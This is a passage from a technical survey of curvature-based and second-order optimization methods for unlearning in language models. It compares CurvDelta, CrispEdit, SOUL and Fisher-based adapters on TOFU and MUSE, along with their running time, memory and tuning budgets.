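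It is unclear which curvature estimate the Sophia runs used. The main text names Hutchinson's estimate, but the appendix names SophiaG, the variant that estimates curvature from squared gradients. If the appendix is right, Sophia's mixed results on TOFU aren't a test of the true Hessian.

To isolate the effect of equalizing the singular values of the momentum matrix, Choi and colleagues raised them to a power $p$ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary momentum and 0 gives Muon, and rescaled every step to the same average size. Utility increased as $p$ fell, both for unlearning with GradDiff or NPO and for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Equalizing the singular values therefore seems to harm the model less even when the step size is fixed, and the benefit isn't specific to unlearning.

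In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep the strongest directions of the unlearning gradient and delete the weak ones, whereas Muon gives all directions equally large steps. They argue that a direction can be weak because large forget and retain gradients cancel there, so moving along it helps one goal at the expense of the other. But their average gain on TOFU is only 0.0125, which is too small to show that Muon's approach is wrong.

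The only one of these matrix optimizers that Choi and colleagues put through relearning is SOAP. They made a model forget 20 authors and then trained it on a random tenth of the forget set. Throughout, they measured *extraction strength*,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{L},$$

where $L$ is the length of an answer and $k$ is the earliest position from which the model completes the rest correctly. With GradDiff, NPO and RMU alike, the SOAP model ended with lower extraction strength than the AdamW model. With NPO and SOAP, it stayed close to the retrained model throughout.

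SOAP captures far more of how gradients vary together than AdamW does, so this result contradicts a general rule that optimizers with less information give more durable forgetting. It is also the best evidence that richer second-order statistics can help forgetting last, although these statistics aren't the Hessian itself. Again, the result could also be explained by how far the optimizer moved the model from the original. For the 20-author task, SOAP's best learning rate was between one and four times AdamW's, depending on the model and objective, and Choi and colleagues found that SOAP with RMU moved the model's internal representations of the forget set farther from their original values.

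Experiments outside unlearning show that optimizers commonly differ in how they move the weights. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), with each optimizer at its best learning rate, Muon changed more of the weights than AdamW and produced a larger total change. Muon's change was spread over hundreds of directions per matrix, while AdamW's was concentrated in 5 to 19. A change like Muon's might survive rounding well.

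These optimizers can be combined with a sharpness penalty. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) adds a SAM-like term to Muon during pre-training. After 4-bit compression, plain Muon's perplexity rose by about 4% in one setting and 11% in another, and one of the sharpness-aware versions degraded least on a model with 70 million parameters. This supports the idea that flatness helps an ordinarily trained model keep what it has learned when its weights are rounded. After unlearning, however, rounding must not turn the model back into the original.

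## Restricting unlearning updates to low-curvature directions

Some methods keep the same loss and optimizer but restrict unlearning updates to low-curvature directions, which are directions in weight space that hardly affect the model's behavior on the retain set. This use of curvature has better evidence than Newton steps or Sophia, mainly because one experiment replaces the low-curvature directions with an equal number of random ones. However, the main results come from one group testing its own method, and that group reports no relearning or quantization tests.

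### The cost of moving along each direction

The earlier estimate of the damage to the retain set, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_r\delta$, assumes that training reached a minimum, which it usually doesn't. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the model's predictions change, whether for better or worse:

$$L_{\text{pres}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

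Here $\theta_0$ is the original model. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The original model is therefore at an exact minimum of this loss, however incomplete its training was, and the slope term is zero. To second order,

$$L_{\text{pres}}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

The Hessian of such a loss has two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the KL divergence, and the second from the curvature of the network's outputs, multiplied by the slope of the divergence. That slope is zero at the original model, so only the first part remains there. It has no negative eigenvalues, and for a language model it equals the Fisher information. Xiao and colleagues estimate it with answers sampled from the original model rather than using the less accurate empirical Fisher.

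Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, which are perpendicular directions in weight space, and $\lambda_i$ the curvature along each. Writing $\delta = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$ gives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta = \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\alpha_i^2, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i\alpha_i^2.$$

A change of a given size therefore raises the loss less along a flat direction than along a steep one. Neural networks tend to have a few steep directions and many flat ones, so an update can avoid the steep ones and still have many directions available.

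### CurvDelta's two-sided projection

CurvDelta approximates $G$ with K-FAC. Of K-FAC's two matrices for each layer, $K_{\text{in}}$ comes from the layer's inputs and $K_{\text{out}}$ from the gradients at its output. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate both matrices for every adapted layer on the retain set, once, before unlearning starts.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix and sort them by eigenvalue. A weight change that responds to input direction $j$ and writes to output direction $i$ has curvature $\lambda^{\text{out}}_i\lambda^{\text{in}}_j$.
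3. In each matrix, mark the fewest leading eigenvectors that together hold a share $\gamma$ of the eigenvalue sum. Call their numbers $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{in}}$, and collect them as the columns of $U_{\text{out}}$ and $U_{\text{in}}$.
4. Build the projections $P_{\text{out}} = I - U_{\text{out}}U_{\text{out}}^\top$ and $P_{\text{in}} = I - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^\top$, which delete those directions.
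5. Train a matrix $D$ without restrictions, but add only its projection to the layer's weights:

$$\Delta W = P_{\text{out}}\,D\,P_{\text{in}}.$$

The right-hand projection removes the part of the update that responds to the strongest input patterns on the retain set. The left-hand projection removes the part that changes the outputs that most affect predictions on that set.

The threshold is stricter than it sounds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each matrix keeps at most 10% of its eigenvalue sum, so the allowed directions contain at most 1% of the layer's estimated curvature. The steepest of them has curvature $\kappa = \lambda^{\text{out}}_{r_{\text{out}}+1}\,\lambda^{\text{in}}_{r_{\text{in}}+1}$, which gives a bound over all layers $l$:

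$$L_{\text{pres}} \le \tfrac12\sum_l \kappa_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\Delta W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weight changes in the layer.

CurvLoRA applies the same projections to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with less memory. LoRA represents the change to a layer's weights as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices and trains only those.

The bound is proved for the quadratic K-FAC model but doesn't hold for real networks. Xiao and colleagues measured the actual KL divergence on the retain set after unlearning with CurvLoRA. The table shows four of their nine settings.

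| Learning rate and $\gamma$ | Measured KL | K-FAC estimate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, 0.9 | 0.013 | $5.2\times10^{-10}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.0001, 0.5 | 0.039 | $5.8\times10^{-9}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.0005, 0.9 | 0.041 | $3.6\times10^{-9}$ | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.0005, 0.5 | 0.074 | $9.1\times10^{-8}$ | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ |

The measured change is between 2,400 and a million times the supposed upper limit. Xiao and colleagues note the difference in scale and emphasize that all three quantities follow the same trends. This is true as long as either the learning rate or $\gamma$ stays fixed, but the second setting has a bound about 15 times as large as the third and slightly less measured change.

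The ratio of measured change to estimated change varies about thirtyfold, whereas a simple scaling mistake in the K-FAC matrices would make every estimate wrong by the same factor. Perhaps the updates are too large for a quadratic approximation, or interactions between layers, which K-FAC leaves out, dominate. The theory is useful for choosing update directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the updates will preserve the behavior the model is meant to retain.

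### Projected gradients and Adam

An earlier method projects the gradient instead of the weight change. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, designed it for editing facts in a model, not for unlearning. They rotate each layer's gradient $Q$ into the K-FAC eigenvectors, set the steep entries to zero, and rotate back:

$$Q_{\text{proj}} = V_{\text{out}}\Big[\big(V_{\text{out}}^\top Q\,V_{\text{in}}\big)\odot M\Big]V_{\text{in}}^\top,$$

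where $V_{\text{out}}$ and $V_{\text{in}}$ contain all the eigenvectors, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if $\lambda^{\text{out}}_i\lambda^{\text{in}}_j$ is below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

CrispEdit thus selects pairs of directions by the product of their eigenvalues, while CurvDelta discards every pair that includes a leading eigenvector. Suppose the output eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the input eigenvalues are 10, 0.5 and 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.9$, CurvDelta removes the top eigenvector on each side, and the remaining pairs have curvatures of up to 0.5. This removal discards the pair with eigenvalues 100 and 0.001, although its curvature is only 0.1. CrispEdit with a threshold of 0.5 would keep that pair.

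With plain gradient descent, projecting every gradient keeps the total weight change inside the allowed space, because a sum of allowed steps is also allowed. Adam breaks this guarantee because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the retain loss has curvature 100 along $(1, 2)$ and 1 along the perpendicular direction $(2, -1)$. Every projected gradient is then a multiple of $(2, -1)$, but Adam evens out the two entries, so the weights move along $(1, -1)$. A tenth of this step's squared length lies in the steep direction, which is enough to increase the quadratic term of the retain loss about 11 times as much as an allowed step of equal length would.

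CurvDelta avoids this problem because it applies the projection after Adam's update, so Adam can change $D$ in any way. In the example, a change of $(1, -1)$ in $D$ becomes a change of $(1.2, -0.6)$ in the weights, which is again a multiple of $(2, -1)$.

In practice, projecting the weight change instead of the gradient makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches with identical projections on TOFU's 20-author task, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and SimNPO. Projecting the weight change raised utility by 0.2 points at one learning rate and 0.5 at another. Forget quality also improved, with p-values rising from 0.02 to 0.08 and from 0.21 to 0.64, but TOFU's p-value formula implies that the gap to the retrained model shrank by only about 0.02 each time.

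CrispEdit reached a utility of 61.5 in this setting, about four points lower than either version. Most of CurvDelta's lead over CrispEdit must therefore come from something other than Adam. One possible source is the threshold, since CrispEdit at $\gamma = 0.9$ leaves up to 10% of the total curvature, ten times as much as CurvDelta can leave. The KL divergence on the retain set fits this explanation. It was 0.75 for CrispEdit, 0.62 for unrestricted fine-tuning and 0.15 for CurvDelta.

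CrispEdit works well for model editing, its original purpose. Ikram and colleagues used it to teach Llama 3 8B 3,000 new answers, with curvature estimated on Wikipedia text. On prompts in a question-and-answer format, the edited model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 76.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 73.5% before editing, while the fine-tuned model dropped to 50.0%. Teaching a new answer is easier than unlearning in one respect, because the desired output is known and the loss has a natural lower bound.

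### Forgetting 20 fictional authors

Xiao and colleagues compared CurvDelta and CurvLoRA with five other methods on TOFU. All ran for ten epochs with the same optimizer, an 8-bit version of AdamW. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 20-author task. The first number in each cell is the base-10 logarithm of TOFU's forget quality, and a value above −1.3 passes the usual test. The second is model utility, which was 62.7 for the original model and 64.6 for the retrained one. OPLoRA keeps a LoRA update perpendicular to directions derived from the original weights and uses no curvature.

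| | SimNPO | NPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −1.4 / 38.9 | −1.0 / 57.2 | −23.0 / 0.0 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 / 42.0 | −1.0 / 60.7 | −190.3 / 47.5 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 / 63.2 | −1.6 / 63.7 | −228.7 / 65.5 |
| LoRA | −13.5 / 64.6 | −26.1 / 58.5 | −38.7 / 47.3 |
| OPLoRA | −15.5 / 62.9 | −8.6 / 68.0 | −204.2 / 60.6 |
| CurvLoRA | −3.7 / 62.5 | −2.3 / 66.9 | −236.0 / 63.3 |

With SimNPO, CurvDelta and full fine-tuning forget about equally well. Their p-values of 0.08 and 0.04 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but the underlying gaps are nearly the same, at 0.09 and 0.10. They differ mainly in utility, where CurvDelta is 24 points ahead. LoRA also keeps its utility, but it is far from the retrained model on the forget set.

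With NPO, CurvDelta scores 6.5 points higher on utility than fine-tuning but fails the forgetting test that fine-tuning passes. As with SOUL, how much the method helps depends on the objective.

Restricting updates to low-curvature directions protects the retain set, but the GradDiff results show that it doesn't stop an unbounded forget loss from overshooting. CurvDelta keeps a utility of 65.5, while full fine-tuning destroys the model. However, CurvDelta's forget quality is close to the minimum of about −239, the score if the two models' truth ratios on 400 questions didn't overlap at all. On the 10-author task, CurvLoRA with GradDiff scores −118.7, exactly the minimum for 200 questions.

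Xiao and colleagues tested CurvDelta on three models with two forget sets and three objectives. It had higher utility than full fine-tuning in all 18 cases, by at least 3.9 points. With NPO and SimNPO, it passed the forgetting test in 11 of 12 cases, while full fine-tuning passed in 6. However, the fine-tuning baseline for GradDiff on the 20-author task has the same three scores for a Llama model as for a Qwen model, which suggests a copying error.

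Tuning is harder to judge because the list of TOFU settings includes five values of $\gamma$, which full fine-tuning doesn't use, but no learning rates, and Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they chose which run to report. In the comparison with projected gradients, raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ moved CurvDelta's log forget quality from −1.1 to −0.2, a larger change than many of the differences between methods. The tables also have no error bars.

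### Low-curvature, high-curvature and random spaces

Any restriction on an update might protect the model simply by weakening the update. LoRA also restricts the weight change, and models trained with it often keep their utility but forget little. A comparison of CurvDelta with full fine-tuning therefore can't show that curvature matters.

Xiao and colleagues tested this directly with SimNPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 20-author task. They confined the update to one of three spaces of equal dimension: CurvDelta's low-curvature space, a space of high-curvature directions, or a random space. They ran each at several learning rates and plotted utility against the probability of the forgotten answers.

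In the low-curvature space, higher learning rates produced more forgetting while utility held steady. In the other two spaces, the model lost utility at the highest learning rate and still forgot less. The result therefore depends on which directions are updated, not just how many. The paper gives this result only as a plot, but the trend is clear.

This is the strongest evidence in the literature that a curvature estimate improves language-model unlearning. It includes the uninformative control that the tests of Fisher Removal and SOUL lacked, and it compares several learning rates instead of one tuned setting per method.

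The low-curvature, high-curvature and random spaces may overlap substantially. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, and $\gamma$ removes 400 directions on each side, about 81% of all dimensions remain. A random space of that size contains most of every steep direction, so training in it would resemble ordinary fine-tuning. The high-curvature space would share most of its directions with the low-curvature one. The result would be just as strong, but the benefit would come from excluding a small number of steep directions rather than from finding especially good flat ones.

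Removing directions probably increases forgetting because it reduces conflict between the forget and retain losses. In directions that both sets depend on, the two losses push the weights opposite ways, so the update makes little progress. The retain loss counteracts the update much less in flat directions. Consistent with this explanation, raising $\gamma$, which removes more directions, generally lowered the probability of the old answers further and left utility stable.

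The experiment doesn't show which part of the K-FAC estimate produces the benefit. The input matrix $K_{\text{in}}$ only records which activations are common on the retain set. It contains no derivatives, so a method that used it alone would hardly count as second-order. Ikram and colleagues tested different projections on LeNet-5, an image network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, projecting the gradients for clothing away from the directions important for digits. Projections based on the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix or K-FAC balanced the two tasks better than projections based on activations alone. This suggests that the gradient information is useful too, but nobody has reported the same comparison for language-model unlearning.

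The equal-size experiment also used only one model, one objective and one forget set. Repeating it with NPO and on real text would test whether the finding holds more broadly.

### Did every method use the same retain loss?

CurvDelta uses K-FAC to extract information from the retain set before training starts. If full fine-tuning didn't use that set, comparing the two methods would have the same flaw as comparing Fisher Removal with gradient ascent. Xiao and colleagues include a retain term in their formula for GradDiff, but their formulas for NPO and SimNPO contain only the forget loss.

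The scores suggest that a retain loss was present anyway. After NPO, the OPLoRA model has a utility of 68.0, more than five points above the original model. OPLoRA takes its directions from the original weights, not from retain data, so training only to forget is unlikely to have raised utility, whereas continued training on the retained authors would. If all the runs included this loss, CurvDelta's advantage is in addition to the loss's benefit, which makes the result more impressive. But the weight of the retain loss is unknown, and a larger weight might have helped full fine-tuning more than it helped CurvDelta.

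### Mixed results on the Harry Potter books

The books from MUSE give a less favorable picture. These are the scores with SimNPO on Llama 2 7B.

| | Recited text | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| Retrained model | 14.2 | 29.5 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.3 | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| CrispEdit | 14.3 | 29.2 | 53.8 |
| CurvDelta | 11.6 | 32.1 | 55.8 |
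| LoRA | 31.6 | 31.1 | 53.4 |
| OPLoRA | 18.5 | 29.3 | 58.2 |
| CurvLoRA | 20.0 | 31.2 | 57.6 |

CurvDelta reproduces the least text, half as much as the fine-tuned model, and scores nine points higher on the retain questions. But it answers more questions about the books than the fine-tuned model does, and OPLoRA, which uses no curvature information, retains more. CrispEdit comes closest to matching the retrained model on forgetting, within 0.3 points on both scores. All the methods lose at least nine points on the retain questions, while retraining loses almost none.

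With NPO, CrispEdit beats CurvDelta on all three measures. It scores 13.3 on recited text, 29.0 on forget questions and 59.2 on retain questions. CurvDelta scores 6.3, 16.2 and 51.3, so it forgets too much by both forgetting measures and retains less. With GradDiff, CurvDelta nearly eliminates recitation (0.5) and scores 65.5 on retain questions, but its 39.7 on forget questions is well above the retrained model's score. CurvLoRA with GradDiff does better on forget questions, at 28.3, and scores 20.9 on recited text and 61.1 on retain questions.

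Curvature-based restrictions usually help on the books, but no single version is best across objectives, and a restriction that doesn't use curvature is competitive with SimNPO. No experiment on the books compares restrictions of equal size, so the effect of choosing good directions can't be separated from the effect of restricting updates at all.

### Fisher information as a starting point

Some older methods use curvature-like information only to choose where training begins. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, introduced FILA, which estimates Fisher information for each weight on the forget set and on the retain set. It then initializes LoRA's two thin matrices, $A^*$ and $B^*$, with the part of the original weights that matters much more for the forget set. To leave the model's initial behavior unchanged, it subtracts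 the same part from the frozen weights:

$$W^* = W - B^*A^*.$$

FILA lets training concentrate on the weights important to the forget set, but training can still change other weights. FILA also scores each weight separately, so it can miss a high-curvature direction that combines many weights.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues introduced VILA, a successor to FILA that corrects the Fisher estimate. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that Fisher information measures a gradient's variance only if the gradient averages to zero. If a weight's gradients on two examples are 0.9 and 1.1, their mean square is 1.01 but their variance is 0.01. The average can easily be nonzero when the estimate uses answers from the data set instead of sampling them from the model.

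In the TOFU experiments by Xiao and colleagues, CurvLoRA forgot better than VILA in all six comparisons that used NPO or SimNPO on the 20-author task. VILA with SimNPO on the 8-billion-parameter model had the highest utility of all, 66.8, but its log forget quality was −8.4. With NPO, VILA's utility fell to 26.7 on that model and 0.3 on Qwen. These results may understate what the Fisher-based adapters can do, because Cha and colleagues designed FILA for use with a different bounded loss, the inverted hinge loss, which this comparison omits.

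### Memorized text in the flat directions

Restricting updates to flat directions works only if changes along those directions can alter the unwanted knowledge. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give a reason to expect this for recited text. The loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply, but in directions specific to that passage. When the loss is averaged over millions of tokens, the curvature in those directions nearly disappears, while directions that many texts share stay sharply curved. Memorization therefore relies on directions in which the average loss is flat.

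They tested this with an edit that deletes the parts of the weights that lie in the flat directions, whereas CurvDelta trains along those directions. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept only the components that held 60% of the curvature. The edit did not use a forget set, though they used memorized passages to choose the layers. The comparison includes BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off, and an edit based on the singular values of the weights, which uses no curvature.

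| | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Merullo and colleagues count the lower score on quotes as an advantage over BalancedSubnet, which never trained on them. For unlearning, the lower score is closer to a drawback, because someone who asks for certain passages to be removed usually wants the model to remember famous quotations. The paper's appendix also describes the quotes as a check on knowledge that should survive. The edit is a good way to reduce recitation in general, but it can't target a forget set.

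The singular-value edit does about as well on this model, so curvature isn't necessary for the effect. On the 1-billion-parameter version, K-FAC led more clearly on the quotes, at 27.7% against 39.6%.

The edit also damaged other abilities that depend on narrowly used directions. The model kept 95% to 106% of its score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on rare facts, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%.

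The directions that rare facts and arithmetic depend on may show low curvature in a small retain set, in which case CurvDelta's projection won't protect them. TOFU's utility score wouldn't reveal a loss of arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues' experiments on teaching models mathematics give some idea of the risk. Llama 2 7B's score on trivia questions fell from 64.4% to 58.7% under CurvDelta, with curvature estimated from 256 web texts, and to 44.9% under full fine-tuning. A first-order remedy, mixing the same kind of web text into the training data, kept the score at 59.8% and taught the model slightly more mathematics. On a smaller Gemma model, though, that remedy scored only 13.9%, against 32.5% for CurvDelta.

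### Would the forgetting last?

Xiao and colleagues report no relearning, quantization or probing tests. There is some reason to expect that later fine-tuning on text like the retain set would do little to undo the forgetting, because the gradients along CurvDelta's allowed directions should be small.

Relearning on forget examples is different because the attacker's optimizer doesn't project its updates, and the gradient of the forgotten text can point back along the directions that unlearning used. Resistance to 4-bit rounding probably depends mostly on how far the weights have moved, and CurvDelta limits the direction of the change but not its size.

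Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memorized text completely, and they expect it would probably resurface if their edited models were trained further. The obvious first step for CurvDelta is the relearning test that Choi and colleagues applied to SOAP.

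## Running time, memory and tuning effort compared

CurvDelta takes almost twice as long to run as ordinary fine-tuning, while SOUL takes about as long as AdamW. A method that uses more resources should beat a baseline given the same resources, including at least optimizer steps, running time, memory, and the number of hyperparameter settings tried. Most of the experiments give every method the same number of epochs, which equalizes the steps but can leave the other three very unequal. Papers give the least information about the number of settings tried, which may matter most.

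### The cost of each use of curvature

The table lists what each method needs beyond ordinary unlearning with AdamW. The entries follow from the algorithms and are not measurements.

| Use of curvature | Extra computation | Extra numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL with squared gradients | Almost none | None |
| Sophia with sampled answers | One more gradient at each refresh | None |
| SAM on the forget loss | One more forget gradient per step | About one per weight, to undo the shift |
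| Randomized smoothing, three shifts | Two more forget gradients per step | About one per weight |
| Fisher Removal | 1,024 retain gradients per estimate | 48 per weight |
| K-FAC projection | One pass over a retain sample, then a projection at every step | Two to three per weight while estimating |

In ordinary training, SAM doubles the computation because it needs two gradients per step. In unlearning, Fan and colleagues shift the weights only for the forget loss, so each step takes two forget gradients and one retain gradient, compared with one of each for plain NPO. If the batches are the same size, each step takes 50% more computation. In the time SAM needs for its 125 steps on WMDP, plain NPO could run about 187 steps.

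Gradient-free steps are harder to compare because their computation depends on how many random directions they test. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. Testing one random direction takes two forward passes. A gradient-free step therefore takes less computation than an AdamW step if it tests one direction, and much more if it tests ten. Step counts alone don't show whether the hybrid method of Lang and colleagues used more computation than its baseline. The hybrid also loses the main memory advantage of gradient-free training, because its Adam steps still need backpropagation.

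SOUL and AdamW should use nearly the same amount of memory. Each keeps two running averages per weight, which take up 56 GB for 7 billion weights at four bytes per number. Fisher Removal needs far more if the program holds all of its 48-by-48 blocks at once, because they contain 48 numbers for every weight, or about 130 billion numbers for the largest model that Gu and colleagues tested.

K-FAC stores two square matrices, called factors, for each weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, the factors contain 138 million numbers, while the matrix itself has 45 million. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with three matrices of about this size and four of 4,096 by 4,096. Storing separate factors for all of them takes 17.5 billion numbers, or 70 GB at four bytes each. The time needed to find a factor's eigenvectors grows with the cube of its width, so the 11,008-wide factor takes about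 19 times as long as the 4,096-wide one.

### SOUL and AdamW take the same time

On TOFU, Jia and colleagues measured a running time of 30 minutes for GradDiff with either AdamW or SOUL. PO took 30 minutes with AdamW and 31 with SOUL, and NPO took 32 and 35 minutes, respectively. SOUL adds so little time because its curvature estimate reuses a gradient already computed.

The three extra minutes under NPO probably don't come from the optimizer. Its update requires the same computation whatever the loss is, and under GradDiff that computation made no measurable difference to running time. The gap may only reflect normal variation between runs.

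SOUL's gains on TOFU therefore hold at equal numbers of steps, equal time and probably equal memory. This removes one possible objection to the GradDiff result, but differences in tuning may still have affected it. The grid search ended with different values of the retain weight $\lambda$ for the two optimizers, and the size of the search is unknown.

Tuning time adds up quickly even when each run is short. Three learning rates and three values of $\lambda$ make nine runs, or four and a half hours at 30 minutes each. Sophia has four further constants, and trying two values of each would make the search 16 times as long, or 72 hours. If someone searched over these constants for SOUL but left AdamW's at their defaults, SOUL would get much more tuning time than AdamW, even if their runs took equally long.

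### CurvDelta's running time and memory

Xiao and colleagues give the most useful measurements of computing resources in this literature. They ran SimNPO on TOFU's 20-author task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA L40 graphics card. The times include estimating the curvature. The last column shows how many complete runs fit into ten hours.

| | Running time | Relative to fine-tuning | Peak memory | Runs in 10 hours |
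|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 537 s | 1.0 | 27.5 GB | 67 |
| CurvDelta | 1,004 s | 1.9 | 38.4 GB | 35 |
| CrispEdit | 2,482 s | 4.6 | 40.8 GB | 14 |
| LoRA | 674 s | 1.3 | 17.9 GB | 53 |
| OPLoRA | 882 s | 1.6 | 18.0 GB | 40 |
| CurvLoRA | 866 s | 1.6 | 24.4 GB | 41 |

CurvDelta needs 40% more memory than full fine-tuning, probably in large part because it keeps the original weights frozen and trains a separate matrix of the same size for every adapted layer. CurvLoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning but more than LoRA. OPLoRA, which uses no curvature, takes about as long as CurvLoRA. Much of CurvLoRA's extra time therefore seems to come from restricting the update rather than from using curvature.

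CrispEdit is much slower than CurvDelta because it selects pairs of eigenvectors, which requires keeping all of them. Suppose a 4,096 by 11,008 layer has 400 steep directions on each side. CurvDelta keeps only those 800 eigenvectors, about 6 million numbers, and discards the large K-FAC matrices before training. CrispEdit keeps the full set of eigenvectors, 138 million numbers, and a mask with 45 million entries. One projection also takes about 19 times as much arithmetic in CrispEdit as in CurvDelta.

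Given CurvDelta's 1,004 seconds, full fine-tuning could run for almost nine more epochs, but that probably wouldn't help it much. With SimNPO, fine-tuning already forgets roughly as well as CurvDelta. Its weakness is lost utility, which further unlearning steps could easily make worse. A second run with a different learning rate or retain weight would be a better use of the time.

The gap widens when tuning is included. Xiao and colleagues list five values of the threshold $\gamma$ for TOFU. Trying all five at a single learning rate takes 5,020 seconds, long enough for nine complete fine-tuning runs. Using those nine runs to search over the learning rate and retain weight might recover some of the utility that full fine-tuning loses. This objection applies much less to the experiment that compares low-curvature with random directions, because both versions project their updates and should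 use about the same compute per run.

### How much reuse saves

CurvDelta's curvature estimate doesn't depend on the forget loss or the learning rate, so, as Xiao and colleagues point out, one estimate can serve many runs. They don't report the time for the estimate separately, but their measurements put an upper bound on it.

CurvLoRA takes 192 seconds longer than LoRA, a difference that includes the curvature estimate and the projections. The estimate therefore takes at most 192 seconds, unless a CurvLoRA training step is faster than a LoRA step, which is unlikely. CurvDelta uses the same kind of estimate, so at least 812 of its 1,004 seconds are training time. Even if it reused the estimate indefinitely, CurvDelta would take about 1.5 times as long as full fine-tuning.

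Reusing a curvature estimate works best during a hyperparameter search, where the model and the retain set stay fixed. It works less well when removal requests arrive one after another. Each request moves examples from the retain set to the forget set, so an old estimate may protect directions that have to change for the model to forget those examples. Each round of unlearning also changes the model, while the old estimate still describes the earlier one.

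A small sample reduces this problem because re-estimating the curvature from it takes less computation. CurvLoRA's results hardly changed when Xiao and colleagues varied the sample of retain data from a quarter of the forget set's size to four times its size (100 to 1,600 examples on this task). One could also estimate the curvature on general text that nobody is likely to ask to have removed, though that would protect the retained authors less directly.

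### Why the number of trials matters

Trying more settings improves the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 runs is 2.3 points above the mean and the best of 25 runs is 3.9 points above it, so the method with 25 runs would appear 1.6 points better by chance. Many of the utility gains reported for second-order methods with NPO are about this size or only a few times larger.

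The effect is larger when the settings do matter, as the learning rate does in unlearning.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the claimed speed-ups of new optimizers in pre-training, the task Sophia was built for, shrink when AdamW is tuned as carefully. The same could be true in unlearning.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to unlearning. Pre-training minimizes one loss over a very long run, and researchers mostly ask how soon an optimizer reaches a given value. Unlearning takes a few hundred or a few thousand steps with two competing losses, and the main question is what the model loses besides the material it is meant to forget. An optimizer could have no speed advantage in pre-training and still do less damage in unlearning. But there is no reason to expect a poorly tuned baseline to be less misleading in unlearning,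 which seems more sensitive to the learning rate and stopping point.

In some experiments, researchers run similar hyperparameter searches for each method, as Choi and colleagues did when comparing optimizers. Xiao and colleagues tried the same eight learning rates for full fine-tuning, CurvDelta, CurvLoRA and three other methods in their experiments on mathematics and programming. For unlearning the Harry Potter books, they list three learning rates for GradDiff, and six combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ each for NPO and SimNPO.

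### A competition with a time limit

SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public competition on unlearning, came closer than most papers to comparing methods under an equal time budget. Teams submitted code instead of finished models (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, 2025). The organizers ran each program on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, using private forget and retain sets, and discarded runs that took too long. Each team could submit up to five programs, and only the best one counted.

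The organizers had trained 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models to memorize short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The forget and retain sets were about the same size, with 697 and 690 documents. The final score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- a harmonic mean of twelve scores for forgetting and retention
- a score for resisting a membership attack, $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$
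- accuracy on MMLU

For the 7-billion-parameter model, entries with an MMLU accuracy of 0.371 or less were disqualified. This rule excluded entries that achieved unlearning by destroying the model's general abilities.

One team, Lacuna Inc., entered a method based on influence functions and Sophia. Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, call it LIBU and give the time limit as one hour. LIBU trains LoRA adapters in two phases. The first scales the forget gradient by an inverse Fisher diagonal estimated on the retain set:

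$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{g_f}{\mathbb{E}[g_r^2] + \lambda}.$$

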